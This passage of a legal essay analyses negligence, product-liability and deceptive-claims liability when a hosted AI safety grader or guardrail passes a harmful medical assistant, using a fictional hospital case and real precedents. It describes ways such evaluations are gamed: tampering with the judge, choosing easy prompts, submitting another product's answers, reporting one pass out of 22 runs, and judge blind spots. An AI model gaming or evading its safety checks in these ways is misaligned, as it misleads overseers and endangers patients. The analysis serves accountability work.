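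The court held S&P, the bank and LGFS all liable to the councils. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) reports that three appeal judges unanimously upheld the ruling against S&P in 2014. The basic reason was that S&P knew potential investors would rely on its opinion, according to the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*. S&P had also authorised the bank to show those investors the rating.

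Hosted grading has the same weakness, since the party that wants a pass supplies much of the test. But S&P's analysts rated a particular product for investors to see, whereas a self-service host may not know what the product is or who will see the grade. CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* also suggests that a duty to investors is much harder to establish if they can assess the risk themselves or the product is fairly simple.

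Hosts could also argue that a wide duty would drive careful testers out of the market. The Future Society, a nonprofit, told NTIA that putting all the liability on auditors would wrongly assume that they can detect new kinds of risk, and favoured sharing liability with developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established best practices. Limiting the duty to grades that a host knows outsiders will use would partly meet this concern. A host could avoid that duty by telling customers not to show the grades to anyone else, although the service would then be worth less to them.

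### How much care is enough

A wrong grade doesn't prove negligence. The UNSW Centre's *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency* explains that the court found S&P in breach because its process was unreasonable. A host could run a reasonable process and still miss one harmful answer in ten.

American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, using a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

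B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a host could rerun a judge every day on 100 answers that people had labelled harmful, at a cost of $20,000 a year, and that without this check there is a 1% chance each year that undetected tampering causes $4 million in losses. The expected loss is $40,000 a year, twice the cost of the check, so leaving it out would be negligent. The check would easily detect the manipulation described earlier, because the judge would flag about 90 of the answers one day and about 30 the next.

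The law is less clear about how far a host must go in checking its customers. The best guide is the litigation over breast implants from the French company PIP, which secretly filled many of them with an unauthorised silicone gel. European law required a *notified body*, a government-approved certifier, to check PIP's quality system. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance.

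Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body such as TÜV has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if evidence suggests that a device may not comply with the law, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also said that the notified body's role was to protect the end users of medical devices, but left liability to national law. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV had ignored such evidence.

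French claimants had better evidence, thanks to a criminal investigation. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that year. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, and PIP had not falsified its records of the approved gel. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. Other French appeal courts reached very different results that year.

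In May 2023, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, upheld the finding that TÜV had been at fault, because the mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious warning sign (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*, 2023). It also upheld the finding against TÜV's French subsidiary, a subcontractor in the audits, but overturned the ruling on damages and sent the case to the Lyon appeal court. Lyon's decisions could be appealed again, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

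Each woman stood to receive a modest sum. Three months before that ruling, the Aix court had ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). But more than 8,000 people and companies were parties to the 2021 case.

A hosted grader has no role comparable to TÜV's in European medical law, so the TÜV rulings don't create a duty for hosts. But they suggest a sensible level of care for a host that does owe a duty. The host shouldn't have to investigate every customer, and customers generally don't want it looking through their data. But it should respond to warning signs in records it already examines. For example, if a host's staff review a test before issuing a badge, they should notice if the customer tested one model and put another on sale.

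The finding against TÜV's subsidiary also matters to companies that supply judge models, although it probably doesn't extend to most of them, because the subsidiary audited PIP directly and a company that only supplies a general-purpose model to a host is much less involved in the testing.

### Whether it was reasonable to rely on the grade

The hospital could have asked to see the assistant's answers and had its own clinicians read a sample. A host could reasonably argue that a hospital is better placed than most buyers to check medical advice, and should have done so.

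If the host pointed to a warning in its documentation, such as Microsoft's, the hospital could reply that it never saw the warning. The hospital could also cite the *Bathurst* trial, where the judge rejected every argument that the councils were partly to blame for their losses. But that ruling would be of limited help, because one witness had called the product in that case "grotesquely complicated", while clinicians can judge an answer about a dose fairly easily.

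Careless reliance doesn't always defeat a claim. In England and most American states, a court can reduce the damages to reflect the claimant's share of the blame, although the rules for negligent statements vary between states. If a court put 30% of the blame on the hospital, it could recover at most $1.82 million of its $2.6 million. The court would not reduce the patient's damages, since a patient can't be expected to audit a hospital's software.

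A clear disclaimer gives the host a stronger defence. In the English case *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), a bank gave a careless credit reference but stated that it did so "without responsibility", and the disclaimer protected it. Rating agencies had also relied on disclaimers before *Bathurst*. A host could print one on every report, where a relying party would read it. A disclaimer that appears only in the customer's contract does much less to warn the hospital.

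### When someone else manipulated the grade

A host may admit that it was careless and still blame the person who manipulated the grade. Courts often treat someone else's deliberate wrong as the real cause of a loss, especially if nobody could have foreseen it. They make an exception when the risk of that wrong is what made the carelessness dangerous. For example, a security guard who leaves a warehouse unlocked can't escape liability for a theft by blaming the thief.

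The precedents support applying this exception to testers. S&P was liable even though the bank had given it a false figure. French criminal courts found that TÜV was a victim of PIP's fraud, but the civil courts still held TÜV responsible for missing the warning signs. One purpose of an outside test is to catch a seller who exaggerates, so a tester can hardly claim that exaggeration was unforeseeable.

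The claimant must also show that proper care would have prevented the loss. In the French case, PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed it. The daily rerun described above would also expose an outsider or a host's employee who had tampered with the judge, but not a customer who had chosen easy prompts or uploaded answers from a different product, because the judge would be working normally. In those cases, the hospital would need to identify another check the host should have made.

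Liability also depends on when the certifier or host should have noticed the problem. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001 onwards. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory, because the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed the mismatch at an audit in November 2004. The same reasoning could defeat the hospital's claim. If the hospital bought the assistant in March because of a false grade, but the first sign of tampering reached the host in June, the host's failure to act then did not cause the purchase. It might still have caused the patient's injury in August, if a prompt warning would have led the hospital to withdraw the assistant.

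### Which losses the hospital can recover

Whether the harm is physical injury or financial loss could decide the case. In *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms* (2021), excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, a shopper complained about a certification that chickens had been humanely raised. The California court pointed the parties to *Hanberry*, but the shopper could not use it without a physical injury. The alternative for financial losses covers only a limited class of people, as the law firm Severson & Werson explains.

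If the host was also legally responsible for the patient's injury, the hospital could generally ask it to contribute to the $400,000 the hospital paid the patient. A claim for contribution depends on the patient's claim against the host, so the hospital wouldn't need to belong to the limited group in section 552.

The hospital would have more trouble recovering the $2.6 million, even if it did belong to that group. Damages for a negligent statement usually put people back where they were before they relied on it, and don't give them the product it described. If the hospital would have bought a safe assistant anyway, it can't make the host pay the full price of the new one. It could claim what it wasted on the old assistant and the extra cost of an emergency switch.

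### Three versions of the case

The strength of a claim depends largely on how the host was involved. Suppose first that the software firm used a *self-service judge*, choosing the model, prompts and metric itself. In the second case, it used a *fixed evaluator*, like Microsoft's, where the host chooses the judge. In the third, the host sold the firm a *badge* reading "Safety tested", with the host's name on it, and let the firm print it in brochures.

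| | Self-service judge | Fixed evaluator | Badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the judge | The firm | The host | The host |
| What the host knew about relying parties | Probably nothing | That customers may share results with auditors | That buyers would see the badge and rely on it |
| Patient's claim against the host | Weak | Arguable | Strong, if the host was careless |
| Hospital's claim for its financial loss | Very weak | Weak | Arguable |

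The hospital's claim over the self-service judge would probably fail at the duty stage, because the host supplied a general tool and did not know about the sale. AWS also forbids customers to imply that it endorses them. The patient might do slightly better if an employee of the host had tampered with the judge, because the host controls its own staff. But the patient would still have to show that the host should have recognised that the judge was necessary to protect patients, and AWS could point to its terms on clinical use.

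The host is more closely tied to the result because the evaluator is fixed. The firm can't replace the evaluator or inspect its full instructions, so it has to trust the host to keep it working. Microsoft also expects some customers to share results with auditors, which makes some outside reliance foreseeable. A court following *Caparo* might still say that Microsoft had no particular purchase in mind. Marketing could be decisive, because a host that advertises its tools as a way to prove that safety controls work, as Microsoft has, will find it harder to argue that it meant the results only for internal use.

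The badge is close to *Hanberry*, since the host takes money to lend its reputation to someone else's product. It also resembles *Bathurst*, because the host authorises the firm to show the grade to buyers. The host would need to do some real checking. If it let the firm upload answers without confirming that they came from the product on sale, a court might compare this to S&P's failure to calculate the volatility figure. A narrow badge such as "Tested for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm" would be safer for the host than "Safety tested", because a hospital would expect much less from it.

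### What the host knew

A host that knows its judge is faulty is in a much worse position, as S&P's conduct in October 2006 illustrates. By 10 October, S&P had realised that the standard version of the bank's product no longer deserved AAA under current market conditions, and had decided that the 15% volatility figure was too low. Yet on 31 October it gave AAA to the notes that the councils later bought. It did not run the model, because it treated the notes as a copy of an earlier issue. One senior analyst had called the ratings "analytical bs at its worst". The Federal Court of Australia found that S&P knew its AAA rating did not rest on reasonable grounds.

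A host could make the same mistake by fixing a judge in the next version but leaving existing customers on the old one. If the host knew that the old version missed dangerous doses and kept selling its grades for medical products, the hospital and the patient could prove carelessness much more easily.

Knowledge can also turn a negligence case into one about *deceit*, or fraud. *Yanase* defines negligent misrepresentation as making a false statement that the speaker honestly but unreasonably believes. Deceit requires a speaker who knows that the statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true, and who generally must also intend others to act on it. In *Ultramares*, the lender lost its negligence claim, but the court allowed a fraud claim to go to a new trial because a jury might find that the auditors had no genuine belief in the accounts. A plaintiff outside the narrow limits on who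 can sue for negligence may therefore still be able to sue for fraud.

A host commits fraud only if it made or adopted a statement it knew was false, such as a badge based on a test it knew had failed. Knowing that an AI grader makes some mistakes isn't enough, since every grader does. The later discussion of disclosure covers when a company "knows" about a weakness that only one employee has noticed.

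Negligence covers what a host should have found out, as well as what it knew. A host that never tests its judge on medical advice will not know how many dangerous doses the judge misses. This makes it harder to prove that the host lied, but the host can still be negligent for not testing. S&P's honest belief in the 15% figure did not help it, because a competent agency would have checked it.

### Claims against the customer

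The software firm is the easier defendant to pursue if it still has money. It showed the hospital the grade to make a sale, so it can hardly deny knowing that the hospital would rely on it. The hospital's insurer has no contract with the firm, but could have a claim under section 552 if the firm supplied the grade to help the insurer set a premium. An insurer that simply found the grade on the firm's website would have a weaker case.

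If the firm deliberately manipulated the grade and used it to win the sale, it committed fraud. It usually can't avoid liability by blaming a single employee, because employers are generally responsible for lies that employees tell in the course of their work, even if the managers knew nothing about them.

A firm can also be liable for passing on a grade that someone else got wrong. After the first AAA rating, potential investors asked ABN Amro whether S&P had allowed for the cost that arose when companies in the index were downgraded. The bank knew that S&P had not. It decided not to raise the matter with S&P because it worried that this would open "a can of worms" and delay its marketing, and it kept using the rating. The court found that the bank had misled investors by using a rating it knew to be unreliable.

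Suppose the firm's own clinicians had found harmful answers in 5% of a sample, but the firm sent the hospital only the 1.2% rate from the AI judge. That figure would accurately report the test result, but the firm would still be misleading the hospital about the product. The same is true of a firm that runs a test 22 times and reports only the one pass.

The developer described earlier, who suspects that harmful answers are getting through and avoids looking into it, is a harder case. Under negligence law, the hospital doesn't need to prove intent, because a reasonable developer would have looked. For fraud, it would have to show that the developer didn't care whether the grade was true. In England, the hospital could bring an easier claim under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, because it bought the assistant from the firm. The firm would then have to prove that it had reasonable grounds to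 believe what it told the hospital.

A firm that honestly trusted a false grade may be both a defendant and a victim, as LGFS was. It had to compensate the councils, partly because it had hidden its own conflict of interest from them, but it also recovered damages from S&P and the bank for nearly A$16 million that it had lost on notes it kept. But a software firm in this position would have a contract with the host, and its claim would be subject to the liability cap.

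When several parties are liable, how much the hospital can collect from each depends on the country's rules. The *Bathurst* trial judge made S&P, the bank and LGFS each responsible for a third of the councils' losses. Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment* reports that the appeal court later allowed one challenge to how the judge divided liability. Under Australia's rules for such claims, each defendant normally pays only its own share. If a court there split $2.6 million equally between the host and the bankrupt firm, the hospital would get $1.3 million from the host and probably little or nothing from the firm. In England, the hospital could usually collect the full amount from the host, which would then have to pursue the firm for its share.

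## Product liability and statutory duties

To win a negligence case, the patient has to prove that someone was careless. A new European law removes that requirement for people injured by defective products, including software. Other statutes let regulators punish false claims about safety, but most don't compensate anyone.

### Liability without fault in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were careful. It replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", so neither directive covered products launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 brought them under the new directive.

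Four definitions determine how the directive applies to AI graders:

- A *product* is any movable item, including software. The recitals (explanatory notes) in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the final text before publication, add that software counts even if customers only reach it through the cloud.
- A *component* is any item, physical or not, that forms part of a product or connects to it.
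- A *related service* is a digital service that the product needs in order to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data in a navigation system. Related services count as components.
- A product has a *defect* if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires.

The hospital assistant is software, and the recitals treat companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. But the recitals also say that information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The software firm could argue that a wrong dose is also just wrong information.

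The patient can reasonably reply that a person wrote the newspaper column, whereas software generates each of the assistant's answers, and the recitals refer to software causing damage "through its execution". The directive would also cover very few chatbots if their answers didn't count. In May 2025, an American judge considered a similar question in a case about a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the chatbot app Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. European courts have not yet decided the question under the new directive.

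If the assistant is a product, the passing grade would not protect the firm. The directive's test is what the public at large can expect, not the 2% limit the hospital accepted in the contract. At 2,000 questions a day, even a true rate of 2% would mean 40 harmful answers daily. Telling patients to check with a doctor wouldn't be enough either, because under the recitals a warning can't make a defective product safe.

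A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The firm's own knowledge is irrelevant to this defence, even if it knew of no problem. A clinician could have found the wrong doses by reading the answers.

### Guardrails and judges

If the firm builds the host's guardrail into the assistant so that every answer passes through it, the guardrail is a component of the assistant. It is probably also a related service, because the assistant could not block dangerous answers without it. The patient could claim compensation from both the firm and the host if a defect in the guardrail made the assistant defective.

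Under the directive, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as the smoke alarm mentioned in the recitals, failed to do so. The host would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that the firm's assistant produced the wrong dose and the guardrail merely failed to stop it. But such a failure is only one of the circumstances that courts weigh, so a single missed answer may not prove a defect.

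The host has a stronger argument if the guardrail was never meant to catch wrong doses, as with a filter for hate and violence. A component's manufacturer is also not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product. The host could rely on this rule if the firm had set a suitable filter to "low" strength and the filter let through answers that a stricter setting would have blocked.

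A judge used only before release is neither a component nor a related service, because it isn't part of the assistant and the assistant would work as before if the host shut the judge down after release.

The patient could still argue that the judge is a product in its own right, because it is software that the host supplies through the cloud. The host would reply that a grade is only information. That reply isn't conclusive, since a blood glucose meter also produces only a reading, and a meter with dangerously wrong readings would surely be defective. Causation is a bigger problem, and it makes the claim weak, though not hopeless. The grade led to the injury only because the firm decided to sell the assistant and the hospital decided to use it, and both could have checked the answers themselves.

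Whether the judge is a component depends on how the firm uses it, not on the type of model. If the firm has the judge score live answers and blocks those that score badly, as AWS's scoring interface allows, the judge is part of the running product. If the judge only grades a sample of the previous day's conversations, the assistant can work without it, so the judge is probably not a component.

A badge might also lead a court to treat the host as a manufacturer. The directive treats a company as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name or trademark on a product, and the recitals include a company that authorises someone else to do so. In a 2022 case about a coffee machine that caught fire, the Court of Justice ruled that Philips could be liable because its trademark was on the machine, although a subsidiary had made it. A court would probably treat a "Safety tested"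 badge differently, because it presents the host as the assistant's tester, not its maker. A host that put its logo on the assistant without explaining its role would take a greater risk.

### Who can claim, and for which losses

Only individuals, not companies or hospitals, can claim for their own losses under the directive. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, along with resulting losses such as medical bills and lost wages. National law determines whether the patient can also recover for pain and suffering. People can claim for damaged property unless they used it only for work, and for lost data only if they never used it for work.

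The hospital therefore can't use the directive to recover its $2.6 million, and the recitals also exclude pure economic loss. But the directive allows a claim by someone who has taken over the injured person's rights. If the hospital or its insurer paid the $400,000 in compensation and national law then transferred the patient's claim to whichever of them paid, that party could seek the sum from the firm or the host.

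An injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product's launch, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

Companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person, but the directive doesn't generally stop them from dividing the cost among themselves. If a defective guardrail made Amazon liable to the patient, Amazon might still recover the money from the firm under its indemnity, unless Amazon's own gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the loss.

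### Getting the evidence

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the connection between them. This would normally be difficult for someone who has only a chat log and a medical record, so the directive helps in stages.

The patient must show that the claim is plausible. The court can then order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, such as the 1,000 test answers and any reviews by its own clinicians. The firm may have to compile records into a form that the patient can understand. The court can protect trade secrets and must keep the order proportionate. If the firm fails to disclose the required evidence, the court will presume that the assistant was defective.

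The court will also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of such a malfunction. Recommending a tenfold overdose in answer to a simple question might be comparable.

If the case is still too technical to prove after disclosure, the patient may need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the injury. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

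These rules make a manipulated grade harder to hide. If the firm produced its 1.2% result as evidence of safety, the patient could ask for the answers it was based on. But the directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so the patient might have to sue the host as well, or rely on national rules, to obtain its records of who changed the guardrail and when.

### When a third party interferes

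Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security weakness.

Suppose an employee of the host secretly weakens the guardrail after launch, and the patient then receives a wrong dose. The firm can't reduce its liability by blaming the employee. It also can't argue that the assistant was safe at launch, because manufacturers remain responsible for later defects in software under their control, including third-party components they chose to build in. The firm would have to pay the patient in full and then seek money from the host.

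If the employee had manipulated the grade instead, the firm's position would be even simpler. The assistant would have been just as dangerous with an honest grade, so the manipulation would explain the hospital's purchase but not the wrong dose.

Article 13 applies only if the product was defective, so if an attacker broke through security that was as good as the public could expect, the firm might not be liable. A court can also reduce the patient's compensation if the patient was careless, for example by ignoring a pharmacist who had corrected the dose. The hospital's failure to read a sample of answers would not reduce it, because the hospital is a third party.

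When several companies are liable, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them. This would help the patient if the firm were bankrupt and the host's guardrail were defective.

### Progress in the member states

Each EU country must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, and the German, Dutch and Slovak bills were furthest along. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

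In a country that misses the deadline, the patient generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, but courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. National laws will also differ slightly. Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions in technical cases.

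### Written agreements under the EU AI Act

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires a written agreement between companies that provide high-risk AI systems and third parties that supply them with AI models, tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of most free and open-source tools are exempt.

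The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added AI models to the article and made breaches punishable by fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The regulation also postponed the article, which now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

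The 2028 date would probably apply to the hospital assistant if it recommends doses for individual patients, because medical device law usually requires an outside body to assess such software. An assistant that gives only general information might not be high-risk. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law offers enough protection to limit the Act's duties, possibly including those in Article 25.

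A guardrail inside a high-risk assistant clearly falls under Article 25(4). It is less clear whether a hosted judge does, because the article covers tools and services "used or integrated in a high-risk AI system", and the firm uses the judge on the assistant rather than in it. *Recital 88*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, supports both readings. It includes "model testing and evaluation" among the purposes of these tools and services, but also describes providers incorporating them into the AI system.

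The broader reading seems better. Developers rarely build testing tools into the products they test, so the recital's reference to testing would mean little if the article covered only built-in tools. But a recital can't extend a law beyond the wording of its articles, and a host could reasonably argue that this one goes further than the article does. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25, which could help resolve the question.

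Even on the broader reading, the host would not have to promise an accurate grade or pay for a wrong one. The firm would mainly gain a reason to ask for the judge's error rates on medical answers and for notice of updates. The host might try to satisfy the article by adding a clause to its online terms. *Recital 90* says the European Commission could recommend voluntary model terms, which might give a small firm better terms to request.

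Another amendment to the Act, which has applied since 2 December 2026, bans companies from supplying AI systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals give prompt guardrails and content filters as examples, and require that safeguards demonstrably work. A provider might use a hosted grade to show that its safeguards work, but a manipulated grade would not make an inadequate filter lawful.

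### Deceptive claims in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* traces the legal test to a 1983 policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. Broadly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't need to prove intent to deceive. Companies also need evidence for factual claims before they make them.

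The FTC has applied this to two automated tools advertised with claims like those a host or its customer might make. accessiBe sold a plug-in, accessWidget, that it claimed could make any website comply with the main accessibility guidelines for people with disabilities. In January 2025 the FTC alleged that the plug-in did not do so for every site. It also alleged that accessiBe had presented articles and reviews as independent without disclosing its ties to the reviewers. The company agreed to pay $1 million, and the FTC's order, made final that April, bars it from claiming compliance without evidence and from falsely describing an endorser as an independent organisation.

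Workado is the closer comparison for a hosted grader because it sold an AI model that labelled text as human or AI-generated. The company claimed that the model was more than 98% accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the model had been trained to classify only academic writing, whereas customers submitted marketing text. The model was right about 53% of the time on non-academic text written by AI.

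The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado didn't have to pay anything. The FTC required it to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports.

A host that advertised a judge as 98% accurate after testing it only on violent text would risk a similar complaint if it sold the judge for medical use. Hosts mostly avoid this risk by not publishing accuracy figures. Microsoft's claim that its tools can help "prove" that safety controls work is harder to test than a percentage, and a court might consider it too vague to be deceptive. The software firm would face more legal risk if it told hospitals that a hosted grade proved its assistant was safe, because that statement resembles accessiBe's claim about compliance.

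These cases are weak precedents because both ended in settlements. The advocacy group TechFreedom noted in a letter to the FTC, *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (March 2026), that none of the agency's AI consumer cases appeared to have produced a decision on the merits.

The FTC has also retreated from holding toolmakers responsible for what their customers do. According to the FTC's *Rytr Order*, the agency approved an order in December 2024 against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of giving users the means to deceive people with fake reviews. Under new leadership, the agency later set the order aside, partly because the complaint had not adequately alleged a violation, as Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* explains. A host is therefore unlikely to face an FTC case just because a customer used its judge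 to mislead a buyer.

The hospital can't sue under the FTC Act because only the FTC can enforce it, but many states have similar laws that allow private claims. Washington's Consumer Protection Act lets anyone sue over a deceptive practice that injured their business or property, even if they never dealt with the company responsible. The hospital could try to recover its $2.6 million under this law from the firm or from a host whose advertising misled the hospital. It would have to show that the practice affected the public interest, which is easier with a national advertising campaign than with one private sale.

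### False safety statements and AI laws

The federal False Claims Act could be more serious for the firm if the US government bought the assistant, for example for a veterans' hospital. A company that knowingly makes false claims to get government money can owe three times the government's loss ($7.8 million on a loss of $2.6 million), plus penalties. The Act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, so it could apply to the developer who suspected that harmful answers were getting through and avoided checking. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle allegations under the Act that it had misrepresented the cybersecurity of machines it sold to federal agencies.

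California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans developers of the most powerful AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. Large developers also can't misrepresent whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

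SB 53 would not cover the hospital's false grade because the grade does not concern a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through dangers such as a model helping with biological weapons. SB 53 could apply if a developer knowingly published a manipulated grade as evidence that its model refuses to help with such weapons. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will add similar penalties for large developers that make false statements.

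Since January 2026, another Californian law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending compensation claims by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was to blame.

Two federal bills from 2025 would change developer liability in opposite directions, but neither is law. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, let injured people sue their developers in federal court, and restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish certain information about how those tools work. The RISE Act would help the firm less if patients used the assistant directly.

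State laws also face a federal challenge. In a proposed policy statement open for comment until 31 July 2026, the FTC (2026) argued that federal law overrides state AI laws that conflict with it, citing Colorado's AI Act as a law that pressures companies to alter their models' outputs. This argument has little bearing on SB 53's ban on false statements, which restricts what companies claim about their models without requiring the models to answer differently.

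The table applies these rules to the fictional case, assuming that the events took place where and when each law applied.

| Law | Who could be liable | To whom | Result in the fictional case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | The firm | The patient, or whoever takes over the patient's claim | Strong claim for the injury |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The host, if its guardrail was built in | The patient, or whoever takes over the patient's claim | Arguable if the guardrail was meant to catch wrong doses |
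| EU Product Liability Directive | The host, if it supplied only a judge before release | The patient, or whoever takes over the patient's claim | Weak claim |
| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | The firm and the host | Regulators | Possible fines from August 2028, but no compensation |
| FTC Act | The firm or the host, for its own claims | The FTC | An order to stop, and sometimes a payment |
| Washington Consumer Protection Act | The firm or the host, for its own claims | The hospital | Possible claim for the $2.6 million |
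| False Claims Act | The firm, if it knew or avoided knowing | The US government, if it was the buyer | Up to three times the loss, plus penalties |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | California's attorney general | Does not apply, because the risk is not catastrophic |

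## Disclosure of known weaknesses in a grader

Most of these laws apply after someone has been hurt or a company has made a false claim. They give a host much less guidance on what to do when it finds a fault in its own judge. Suppose a researcher reports that a hosted judge misses most wrong doses for children, and the host confirms it. Hundreds of customers already hold grades from that judge, and the hospital in the fictional case chose its assistant because of one of those grades. The host has to decide whom to tell, how much to say and when.

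### What counts as a known weakness

A *known weakness* is a specific, repeatable fault in a grader's verdicts that the host has good evidence of but has not disclosed to the people who use the grades. Three other problems are easy to confuse with it but call for different responses.

| Problem | Example | What the host should do |
|---|---|---|
| Known weakness | A judge misses 80% of wrong doses for children, and only the host's staff know | Warn people who may rely on the affected grades |
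| Published limitation | Microsoft's documentation names the groups that its hate and unfairness measure covers | Keep the documentation accurate and easy to find |
| Ordinary error rate | A judge misses one harmful answer in ten, with no pattern to the mistakes | Publish the rate so that customers can correct for it |
| Security flaw in the surrounding software | One customer can read or change another's results | Repair the software and follow the usual security process |

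An accurate overall error rate can hide a weakness. Suppose people label 1,000 answers as harmful and the judge catches 900 of them, a sensitivity of 0.90. Eighty of those answers give wrong doses for children, and the judge catches only 16 of them. It catches 884 of the other 920, or 96%. The host could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 0.90, but a children's hospital would be relying on a judge that misses four in five wrong doses for children.

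A host can turn a known weakness into a published limitation by describing it clearly enough for users to act on, for example by stating that the grader is "not reliable for children's doses." A general warning that AI models make mistakes is too vague for this purpose.

### When the host knows

A host could plausibly start to know about a weakness when an outsider reports it, when the host's staff reproduce it, or when the host decides not to fix it.

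A host could be treated as knowing about a weakness when it receives a report, when it reproduces the problem, or when it decides not to fix it. Receipt of a report is too early, because many reports are wrong and a competitor could send false ones. The decision not to fix the problem is too late, because a host could avoid being treated as knowing by never deciding. Reproduction is the best of the three, but the host needs a deadline for attempting it, or it could leave the report unread.

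EU law does something similar for security incidents. The European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, defines when a manufacturer "becomes aware" of a problem. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance takes this definition from existing rules on data breaches and network security. Under those rules, a company is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty. It can investigate briefly first, but must start promptly. A grading contract could copy this by giving the host 14 days to check a credible report and then treating the host as knowing whatever a competent check would have found.

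The check is a small statistical test. The researcher's own examples aren't enough, because the researcher may have picked the judge's worst mistakes. The host should collect, say, 50 new examples of wrong doses for children and have clinicians confirm the labels. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 would miss about five of them. It would miss 12 or more only about 0.3% of the time, so 12 misses would be good evidence of a real weakness.

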